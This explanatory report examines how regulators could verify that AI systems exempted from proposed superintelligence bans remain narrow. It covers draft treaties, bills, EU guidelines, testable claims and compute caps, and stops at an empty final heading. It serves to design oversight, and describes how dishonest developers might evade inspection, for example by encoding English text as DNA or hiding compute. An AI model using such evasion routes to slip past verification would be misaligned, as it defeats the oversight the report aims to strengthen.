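# Verifying that an exempted AI system remains narrow

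## What the exemptions for narrow AI say and what an inspector has to show

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be much better than people at every intellectual task. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and legislators have written several proposals to ban or pause work on it. Most would exempt other AI, including software that reads medical scans, predicts protein shapes or drives cars. No such ban is in force. If one were, someone would have to check that a system presented as specialised and harmless really was, and that its owner was not using it as cover for forbidden work.

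In this report, a narrow system is an AI system that is competent only at a stated set of related tasks and cannot readily be made competent at others. General capability is competence across many unrelated kinds of task, including ones that were not in the system's training. An exemption is permission to train or run a system that a ban would otherwise cover, given because the system is narrow. The applicant is the company, laboratory or state that claims the exemption, and the inspector is the national regulator, international body or rival state that checks the claim.

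### Training, compute and fine-tuning

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. During training, a program sets the parameters by feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output falls from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to shrink the error. Most of an inspector's difficulties arise because the model's abilities end up spread across the parameters, where nobody can look them up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations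 unlike its training.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. This report's recurring example is the genome model, a hypothetical biological sequence model trained from scratch with 2 x 10^24 FLOP (a 2 followed by 24 zeros). An NVIDIA H100, a standard data-centre chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one chip at full speed would need 64 years to train the model. A thousand chips at half speed would need about 47 days.

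Developers make some specialised products from a base model, which is a model trained on broad data. They often do this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's parameters and usually costs a small fraction of the original training run. The second running example, the clinic assistant, is a medical note-writing product that a company has fine-tuned from an openly released general-purpose language model. Its users see only the note-writing task, but the underlying model may still be able to write software or discuss contract law.

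Developers can also add scaffolding without changing the model's parameters. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. A latent capability is an ability that does not appear in ordinary use but that modest fine-tuning or scaffolding brings out.

### Why a ban would spare narrow systems

The case for an exemption depends on which systems the drafters consider dangerous. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They think the gravest risk comes from systems that stop being passive tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently. A model that only predicts protein shapes is not becoming such a system, and stopping it would do medicine some harm without improving safety.

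Political supporters of a ban make the same distinction. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the ban is "not about AI in general", which he called vital for defence, science and the economy. Some of this is surely tactical, since a ban that also stopped cancer research would have few supporters. But the distinction is also practical, because a rule that covered thousands of harmless projects would leave inspectors less time for the dangerous ones.

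Inspectors can check a flat limit on computing just by counting operations, but to apply an exemption they must judge what a system can do. The exemption also gives anyone who wants to break the ban a reason to describe their project as medical.

### What the proposals provide

The most explicit exemptions are in the MIRI draft of November 2025, a model treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither, so many narrow systems could be trained without approval. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Since a low ceiling also catches harmless projects, Article IV(4) allows a technical body to authorise carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other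 activities, even above the ceiling. Article VIII, on research, permits work on particular applications as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

The genome model, at twice the ceiling, would need an Article IV(4) carve-out. The technical body could not tell from the size of the training run whether the model deserved one, because DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model, took only twice as much compute, about 4 x 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The field of use would not settle the question either, because "medical technology" describes the genome model and the clinic assistant equally well, though one learned from biological sequences and the other began as a general-purpose model.

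Article VIII instead depends on what other people could do with the results. Suppose the genome model's engineers find a way to train any network on long sequences with half the compute. The discovery would help anyone who wanted to build a general model, even if the genome model itself were perfectly narrow.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence instead of their fields of use. Autonomy here means how far a system chooses and carries out sequences of actions without a person approving them. A self-driving car has considerable autonomy but little generality, while a protein-structure model can be superhuman at its task without either. Aguirre argues that the great danger comes from systems that are strong in all three, and that society can keep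 most of the benefits of AI by using tools that lack at least one.

That scheme is more permissive than an exemption for narrow systems, because a very knowledgeable general-purpose model could qualify as a tool if it stayed passive. It is also easier to evade in one respect. Generality and intelligence come from expensive training, but a developer can often add some autonomy with scaffolding, by putting the model in a loop and giving it tools. An inspector who cleared a strong general model because it lacked autonomy would be relying on the absence of the property that is easiest to add later.

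### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and the department's secretary would adjust it each year.

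Neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor the accompanying release mentions an exemption for narrow systems, though short summaries leave clauses out and the bill may still contain one. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By the sponsors' description, a narrow system stays legal by falling outside the definitions. Its developer need not apply for anything, and the government has to notice and object, whereas under the MIRI draft an applicant must ask for a carve-out and justify it.

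The definitions changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains", and it omits the words about modification. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's own definition in much the same way as the release. The summary and the release also both cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow it is.

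The missing phrase matters more to an inspector than the shift from matching to exceeding. With the phrase, latent capability counts, so a system that a week of fine-tuning would make superintelligent is already illegal. If the operative text follows the release, this part of the definition covers only what the system can do as it stands, and a developer could stop one easy step short of superintelligence.

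Another clause could prohibit even a narrow system. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The genome model cannot hold a conversation and used a fifth of the computing that would make it an advanced system, but it might still be unlawful if it were good enough at designing viruses. The pause could also affect the clinic assistant. The Standard reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, so if the assistant's underlying language model took 10^25 operations or more, adapting it for note-writing would apparently have to wait.

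Neither bill has become law. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Democrats won both chambers in November, but on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what shape AI legislation would take. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature, or 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

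### A British bill without a research defence

Britain's counterpart is a private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Such bills rarely pass, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* names parliamentary time and government support as the usual obstacles. ControlAI's draft text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A model that reads scans falls far short of that definition, so it needs no exemption.

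The draft is much stricter about motive. A person charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue that the work was meant to be beneficial, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", so labelling the system as medical would be no defence. The draft also restricts "precursor skills", including the design of biological weapons, but only where the system has the skill "independently", meaning that humans are involved only nominally or too little to really direct it. A genome model that scientists steer at every step would probably fall outside that wording, but the American "uplift" test might cover it.

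### What the inspector has to show

Behind this varied drafting, any exemption worth having depends on the same three findings.

One thing an inspector has to show is that the system is narrow now. This requires establishing what it can do across tasks that the applicant never mentioned. That is difficult because, while a single success at such a task proves that the ability exists, a failure may mean either that the ability is absent or that the tester asked badly.

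The inspector must also show that nobody can easily make the system general. A sensible way to judge this is to compare the data and computing required with what it would take to build a comparable general system without the exempted one. If turning the genome model into a general reasoner would take as much of both as building one from scratch, exempting it gives a cheat very little advantage. If a few days of fine-tuning would be enough, the inspector has approved a general system with a temporary restriction on it. The clinic assistant is the obvious worry because it could behave perfectly in every hospital that uses it and still fail this test.

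The last finding, that the exempted work hides no prohibited work, concerns the applicant's activity more than the model. An applicant could train a real genome model on most of its chips and a forbidden language model on the rest, or develop general training methods under a biology budget. Even the most thorough examination of the finished genome model would reveal neither.

### Two ways to be wrong

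An inspector can make two kinds of error: certifying a system that is not narrow, which is a false clearance, or refusing a harmless one. Making the check stricter generally reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose 1,000 applicants each submit a system, and ten of the systems are not narrow. A check that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly fails 5% of the other 990 will let one dangerous system through and refuse about 50 harmless ones, so most of its refusals will be mistakes. A stricter check that catches 99% and wrongly fails 20% reduces the expected number of false clearances to 0.1 but raises the number of harmless systems refused to 198.

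The numbers are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the stakes will accept losing a lot of medical software to avoid one false clearance. But wrongful refusals also turn honest laboratories against the regime and give them a motive to stop declaring what they do. The example also overstates how well an inspector would do, because it assumes that dishonest applicants fail at a fixed rate. A dishonest applicant will study the check and design its system to exploit the gaps.

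What an inspector has to show also depends on who must be convinced. A domestic regulator can rely on legal penalties. ControlAI's draft, for instance, provides up to two years in prison for giving false information in order to conceal relevant facts, and a regulator with that power can reasonably accept some company records at face value. A rival state has no such power over the applicant and may suspect that the host government is helping to deceive it. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for this lack of trust, with the United States and China each verifying compliance to its own satisfaction. They also concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information, which gives the applicant a legitimate reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its parameters and data.

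Running a lighter check at home than abroad would cause problems, even though it would be simpler, because both checks would cover the same systems. If Washington exempts an American genome model on evidence that Beijing cannot examine or does not believe, Beijing will see the exemption as a loophole and have every reason to create its own. The American and British bills would both commit their governments to seeking international agreements, so a regulator may later have to defend an exemption it granted on trust to an unfriendly counterpart. Useful evidence would hold up even if the applicant and its government were both lying, and an honest applicant could provide it without giving its model away.

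## Writing a claim of narrowness that can be tested

The applicant's declaration, its formal statement of a system's purpose, data, code, compute and use, needs to consist of statements that a test could prove false. An example is "this model answers no more than 29% of these four-choice programming questions correctly". An inspector cannot check the statement "this is a narrow medical model", because an applicant could defend it after almost any test result. If the model turned out to write working software, the applicant could reply that hospitals need software.

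Arms control negotiators have often preferred numerical limits. Scher and colleagues argue that such limits head off disputes over the meaning of vaguer words, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Narrowness has no natural unit like the kiloton, so a drafter has to define it by something else. The main candidates are the system's intended purpose, its training data, its inputs and outputs, and its measured capability.

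### What each definition would let through

Purpose is the easiest test to write down. But the clinic assistant would pass it, because its developer intends it only for writing notes. Any general model would also pass if its owner was willing to lie. The same test would exclude a harmless weather model if the drafters had listed only medicine and driving. Purpose works better as a legal test when it can be checked against physical evidence, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes only in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

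Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend that regulators focus on uses and effects, and regard technical properties such as model size as poor proxies for harm. This seems right for problems like discriminatory hiring software. A ban on superintelligence is different because its supporters fear that a trained model may be dangerous before anyone has put it to a use that a regulator could examine.

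Defining narrowness by training data is sounder, because a model trained only on DNA has had no chance to learn contract law. This definition would also exclude the clinic assistant, as long as the inspector counted the base model's data as well as the fine-tuning data. But "medical data" could include millions of research papers in English, from which a model might learn language, statistics and a good deal of reasoning. And the definition would wrongly exclude a speech-transcription model trained on recordings about every subject, although its task never changes.

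Some definitions depend on how a model learned as well as what it learned from. Wang and colleagues consider self-supervision perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. A self-supervised network learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, so nobody has to label the right answers. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some self-supervised systems have a specific task. The genome model would be one of them if it learned by predicting hidden stretches of DNA. They also hold that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose after fine-tuning for one task, because it still relies on the internal representation that supports all the others. On that view, the clinic assistant is not narrow, even if it writes notes well.

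Inputs and outputs are easier to inspect. A model that can only produce weather maps will not draft a contract. But defining narrowness by inputs and outputs would exclude the transcription model, whose output is ordinary text, and the format of an output can hide its content. For example, a group of four DNA bases has 256 possible combinations, enough to represent every letter and punctuation mark in English. A dishonest developer could encode a library of English books this way, train a model on it, and truthfully declare that the model reads and writes only A, C, G and T.

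Measured capability is closest to what a ban is meant to control, but testers can miss what a model is able to do. A tester who did not suspect the DNA code would find no English in the cheat's model, and one who mistook the clinic assistant's polite refusals for inability would clear it. A strict ceiling could also deny the transcription model an exemption if it had picked up some general knowledge while learning to guess unclear words.

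Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators can test a task-specific system against a clear target, within a bounded set of inputs, and get reproducible results. This helps an inspector check whether the genome model is good at genomics, but to show that it is bad at everything else, the inspector has to sample from an unbounded list of tasks.

### How the European Union draws the line

The European Union already has to separate general models from narrow ones. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows general-purpose models but requires their providers to keep technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition applies however the provider places the model on the market, so a general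 model sold as a medical product still counts as general-purpose.

The act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* rejected a precise list of tasks and capabilities as unfeasible and gave an indicative criterion. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or audio, or can generate images or video from text. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission emphasises language because, in its view, no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

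The criterion is only a starting point, because a general-purpose model must have significant generality and be able to competently perform a wide range of tasks. In exceptional cases, a model meets the criterion but lacks one of these properties, so it falls outside the definition. A model can also have both properties and count as general-purpose without meeting the criterion.

The Commission illustrates the exceptions with models trained on 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that transcribes speech, reads text aloud, sharpens images, repairs damaged pictures or turns lyrics into songs meets the criterion, but it is not general-purpose if that is all it can do competently. Models for chess, video games or weather do not meet the criterion, because they produce the wrong type of output. The most useful example for an inspector is a sound-effects generator that can also produce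 speech but does not stay consistent through a brief conversation. The Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if sound effects are all it does competently. So an ability outside the declared task does not automatically disqualify a system, because it also matters how well the system performs the extra task.

Nearly all of these examples contain an "if", and the guidelines do not explain how a provider would prove that the condition holds. The obvious way is to measure it. But according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*, the April 2025 draft described benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, as "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final text says only that the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

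Researchers at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre have been keener on measurement. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues concluded that the best definition of a foundation model, another name for a base model, would rest on general-purpose capabilities measured by standardised evaluation. The centre later published an external study on how to do this for the AI Act, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). A paper with a similar title, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes scoring models in four cognitive domains, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the scores into a single measure of generality. An inspector would also want to see the separate scores, because the combined score can hide an alarming capability in one domain if the model is weak in the other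 three.

The threshold reflects an administrative choice. The draft had presumed that a model was general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that its examples of models below that level, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative of what the act should cover. It had not found that those models were narrow. The higher figure still left a few hundred models, a manageable number to assess one by one. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* reported at the time that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 at that scale and another 126 that might exceed it.

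The genome model used 20 times the threshold amount. Recital 98 of the act, an explanatory passage, treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. Read alone, it would probably cover the genome model, but the guidelines' condition on outputs probably excludes it. The guidelines do not discuss DNA, but people do not communicate or reason in it, so the Commission's argument for singling out language does not apply. The clinic assistant's underlying model would almost certainly count as general-purpose, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that a company fine-tuning it would rarely take on a provider's duties.

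These are the Commission's interpretations, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one. On 1 May 2026 the Commission's page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 text. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules, which may eventually lead to decisions on borderline models. Even then, the European test could not safely be used unchanged in a ban, because mistaking a general model for a narrow one would falsely clear it, whereas under the EU rules the same mistake means some documentation is missing.

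### An American exclusion for narrow chatbots

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (2026), would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

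The word "unable" is better than a test of purpose because an inspector can check it by asking the system about other topics. But the bill's general definitions leave unclear how many topics make a range and whether a refusal counts as an inability. Suppose the clinic assistant declines to discuss contract law because its developer has instructed it to. That might reasonably be enough under a law meant to protect users, who never see the answers, but an inspector enforcing a ban could not accept it, because anyone with access to the software could delete the instruction in a minute. The clause also lacks an equivalent of the European word "competently", so a bot that answered every off-topic question with nonsense might not qualify.

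### The trouble with defining a ban by its outcome

Some drafters define the forbidden system by what it could do to the world. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". ControlAI's British draft refers to neutralising the armed forces or the government. Both definitions have a serious flaw as operating rules because only the catastrophe itself would prove conclusively that a system meets them, and punishment afterwards is no remedy for human extinction. Before the catastrophe, a prosecutor would have to prove an ability that nobody had seen the system use, and a developer could sincerely deny it. An engineer about to start a training run would not know whether the run was legal.

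To deal with this, the MIRI draft has the parties presume that a developer who exceeds the compute limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the system could do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They chose compute because operations can be counted, while no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training.

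That is a good answer for the ban, but the genome model needs its exemption before training starts, when nobody can say for certain what it will learn. Its claim therefore has to include both facts that an inspector can check in advance, such as the data, the code and the planned compute, and predictions that can be checked only on the trained model. Permission to train should not automatically include permission to use the trained model. The MIRI draft already covers some of this, since its technical body could demand copies of a model during training and halt the run if they showed worrying capabilities. A written prediction would give that body a definite point at which to intervene.

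### A template for the claim

None of the four definitions is adequate alone, but a claim can combine them so that one covers some of another's gaps. The table gives an example of such a claim for each of the two hypothetical applicants. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real regulator would need experiments to set them.

| Term of the claim | Genome model | Clinic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
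| Permitted tasks | Predict the effects of mutations, reconstruct missing DNA and propose enzyme sequences. No design of viruses or toxins. | Draft consultation notes and referral letters for a clinician to edit. |
| Permitted inputs and outputs | Takes DNA, RNA and protein sequences with a species label. Returns sequences and numerical scores. No encoded text. | Takes the consultation transcript and the patient's record. Returns up to 1,000 words under fixed headings. |
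| Ceiling outside the domain | At most 29% on 1,000 unseen four-choice questions about law, programming, mathematics and planning. | The same. |
| Limit on autonomy | Runs search procedures that scientists wrote. Cannot choose tools, use the internet or order DNA. | A clinician approves every note. Cannot order tests, send messages or browse the web. |
| Modification effort | After 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning on any data, with ordinary scaffolding, scores at most five points above a new network of the same design given the same data, compute and scaffolding. | The same. |

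The genome model's applicant would also declare 1,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity equal to 1,000 H100 chips) running for about 60 days. At full speed those chips could perform about 5.1 x 10^24 operations in that time, so the declared 2 x 10^24 FLOP implies they averaged 39% of their maximum speed. If the chips' records showed an average of 80%, the applicant would have to explain roughly another 2 x 10^24 operations.

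The list of permitted tasks rules out viruses and toxins because a narrow system can be dangerous within its own field.

The 29% ceiling allows for luck. A model that guesses will average 25% on four-choice questions, and on a set of 1,000 it will exceed 29% only about once in 500 tries. A model whose real accuracy was 35% would almost always exceed the ceiling and fail. Choosing the questions well and keeping them secret matter at least as much as the number, and both are problems for the tests themselves.

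An inspector would learn almost nothing about the genome model from the ceiling alone, because the model cannot read a question in English and would pass by default. The modification term is more informative because it measures how the model compares with a system built from scratch. A fixed ceiling would not work for this term, since fine-tuning any network on enough English text will teach it some English, even if it knew none before. If the genome model learns much better than a new network, something in its original training was more general than the applicant declared. The comparison would probably expose the library disguised as DNA, since a network that already knew English in code should learn it faster in ordinary letters.

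The effort is set at 10^22 FLOP because the MIRI draft would let anyone train up to that amount without approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips could complete such a run in about a week, and they judge that models trained from scratch at this scale have so far been harmless. A cheat might combine several such runs, so a more cautious inspector could test at 10^23 FLOP, the most the draft allows for any single run that modifies an existing model. Each test would then need ten times as much compute.

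The clinic assistant's developer could honestly commit to the tasks, the formats and the limit on autonomy. The product might also stay under the 29% ceiling if it refused most of the questions. But it would very probably fail the modification test, because modest fine-tuning should restore the underlying model's knowledge of law and programming, while the new network used for comparison would have to learn everything from scratch.

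So the developer should not claim that the assistant is narrow. It might not need to under the MIRI draft, which would let people keep using existing models and fine-tune them lightly without approval. Under a stricter ban, the developer would instead have to claim that the restrictions around a general model will hold. To check that claim, an inspector would have to examine the model, who holds its parameters, and who can change the software.

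## Compute limits that apply whatever the system is for

Most terms of an exemption claim require an inspector to judge what a model can do, and inspectors will sometimes judge wrongly. If a regulator certifies a disguised language model as a genome model, the harm depends heavily on the model's size. A compute limit that also binds exempted systems would limit the harm such a mistake could do, though it would not make mistakes rarer.

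An inspector can also enforce a compute cap by counting operations, without knowing what the system is being trained to do. A developer can't evade the cap by lying about the system's purpose and would have to hide the computing itself. Aguirre similarly argues in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that auditors can measure computing with little ambiguity once good counting rules exist. He cautions that the amount of computing is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

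### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models (post-training). A developer must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The post-training cap is lower because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of those models are public and nobody can recall them, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them.

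A developer could try to lower the count by using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process. The draft prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. The American bill counts integer operations, which should prevent a similar trick.

The draft also requires any connected set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The number 16 comes partly from the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 1.98 x 10^15 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half the maximum. At that rate, 16 chips would perform about 1.6 x 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

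So the owner of a small undeclared cluster could quickly finish any run that needs no approval, but would need two years to reach the size that the draft bans. The genome model would take four years on the same chips. Post-training is a greater concern, because sixteen undeclared chips would reach 10^23 in 73 days. The owner could then complete the largest modification the draft allows without the required report or approval.

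Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double these times. But smaller clusters are harder to find. They expect the authorities to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### Higher limits in other proposals

The 10^25 figure in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a trigger for regulation, not a permanent cap. Stan reports that after the pause, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell systems at or above that figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a requirement for federal approval before deployment. The act's ban on superintelligence would apply to systems of any size.

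Aguirre would require developers to report models that use more than 10^25 FLOP in total or run at more than 10^18 FLOP a second, which is roughly the full speed of 1,000 H100s. His hard caps are 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The total includes all the computing that goes into a model's output, so a developer could not avoid the cap by splitting training into stages. The MIRI limits apply to each run separately and are weaker in this respect.

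Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because he intends it only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He relies on licensing and legal liability to control weaker general systems, and concedes that only a quite low cap is likely to stop general AI from becoming powerful enough to disrupt society. In 2025 his cap was higher than the training compute of any existing model, so at the time it would not have limited a system wrongly cleared as narrow.

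### Which models would need an exemption

For the usual kind of sequence network, engineers can estimate training compute by multiplying the parameter count by the number of items the network processes during training, then by six. An item is a DNA letter for a genome model and a word fragment for a language model. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical sequence models and uses estimates cited by Scher and colleagues for the two real language models.

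| Training run | FLOP | MIRI draft | 10^25 line (American bill and Aguirre's reporting rule) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical DNA model, 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion letters | 6 x 10^21 | No approval needed | Below |
| Hypothetical DNA model, 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion letters | 6 x 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Below |
| The genome model, if it had 40 billion parameters and read 8.3 trillion letters | 2 x 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out | Below |
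| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model | 3 x 10^24 | Banned as a new run | Below |
| gpt-oss-120B, a general language model | 5 x 10^24 | Banned as a new run | Below |
| Hypothetical DNA model, 40 billion parameters, 50 trillion letters | 1.2 x 10^25 | Banned without a carve-out | Above |

Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory could train the smallest of these DNA models without telling anyone. It would need approval for the next one, and only the two largest would need an exemption. The speech-transcription model that the European Commission imagined at 10^24 FLOP would be exactly at the ceiling, so training it on slightly more data would require an exemption too.

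Nearly everything in the table falls below the 10^25 line. A limit there would restrict medicine and biology much less than a lower one, but it would also allow DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. A developer would not need to disguise a model of that size as a genome model, because nothing below the line requires an exemption on grounds of size.

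### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap admits more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 x 10^25 today, which is well above the American trigger. To hold capability constant, the parties would by then have to lower the ceiling to about 3.7 x 10^22 FLOP and the limit on undeclared chips from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, so inspectors would have to monitor individual computers.

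Aguirre cites a slower rate of 2.5 times a year, from research on image recognition. At that rate, the factor after three years is about 16, and the ceiling would have to fall to 6.4 x 10^22. A run that needs no approval would match today's banned runs after 4.2 years at the faster rate and 5.0 years at the slower one, a difference of less than a year. Neither rate necessarily holds for genome or protein models.

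The erosion has probably already begun. Scher and colleagues based their limit on models from August 2025. If the threefold trend held for the following year, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026 with 10^24 FLOP, without exceeding the limit.

Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of normal progress. The parties would have time to lower the cap if progress were steady, but another invention like this might give them very little warning.

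The draft mainly responds by restricting the research that produces such improvements. Runs above 10^22 could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body would learn from monitoring those runs how much progress was happening anyway. The body's director-general could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days in an emergency. After that, the executive council would have to approve the change. The United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a reduction that hurt its own companies.

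If the department's secretary used the American bill's yearly adjustment to divide the 10^25 threshold by three each time, the second cut would lower it to 1.1 x 10^24, and a new run the size of the genome model's would exceed it.

A falling cap will exclude some harmless projects. If methods in genomics improve more slowly than methods for language models, a harmless genome project will lose permission because of progress it could not use. The cap still has to follow progress in language models rather than genomics, because it exists to limit what a dishonest applicant could build, and a dishonest applicant would use the best methods for language models.

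Hardware is also getting cheaper. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $170,000 after three years, and many more people could afford one. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents prevents a faster chip from counting as a single ordinary one, but it doesn't address the growing number of owners.

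### Small models and long runs

Some systems are dangerous even when trained with far less compute than these limits allow. A model that designs viruses does not need to reason about law or write software, so a cap meant to stop superintelligence may not restrict it. Scher and colleagues want someone to monitor whether models at the 10^22 scale remain harmless. But nobody has to report runs below that threshold, so the technical body would need another way to learn about a harmful one.

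An obvious response is to set a lower compute threshold for hazardous subjects. Aguirre would base regulatory scrutiny mainly on general capability, but he says an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This seems right, although it makes the cap less simple. Someone would have to establish that a model had learned virology before applying the stricter limit, and the developer would have a reason to describe the training data as something else.

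Limits on training also don't cover inference, the computing a model uses once it is finished. Since OpenAI's o-series models appeared in 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this trend but leave inference on existing models largely unrestricted, partly because controlling it would be more invasive. They would rather stop training before anyone builds a model that inference could make catastrophic. That approach is reasonable for models under a low ceiling on training compute, but much weaker for an exempted model above it.

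Aguirre's limit on operations per second covers inference, but it is very loose. A simple language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one fragment of a word, because it performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. At the limit of 10^20 operations per second, it could produce 500 million fragments every second. A laboratory could therefore run a huge number of copies of a capable model without exceeding the limit.

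An exempted system could have a much lower limit based on its declared use. The genome model, with 40 billion parameters, would need about 80 billion operations to read one DNA letter. At 10^16 operations a second, or about ten H100s at full speed, it would read a human genome of three billion letters in under seven hours. That rate is a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap and could be enough for many hospitals and laboratories. The limit would only work while the applicant kept the model on chips that inspectors could see, because a copy elsewhere could exceed it.

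### A separate ceiling for exempted systems

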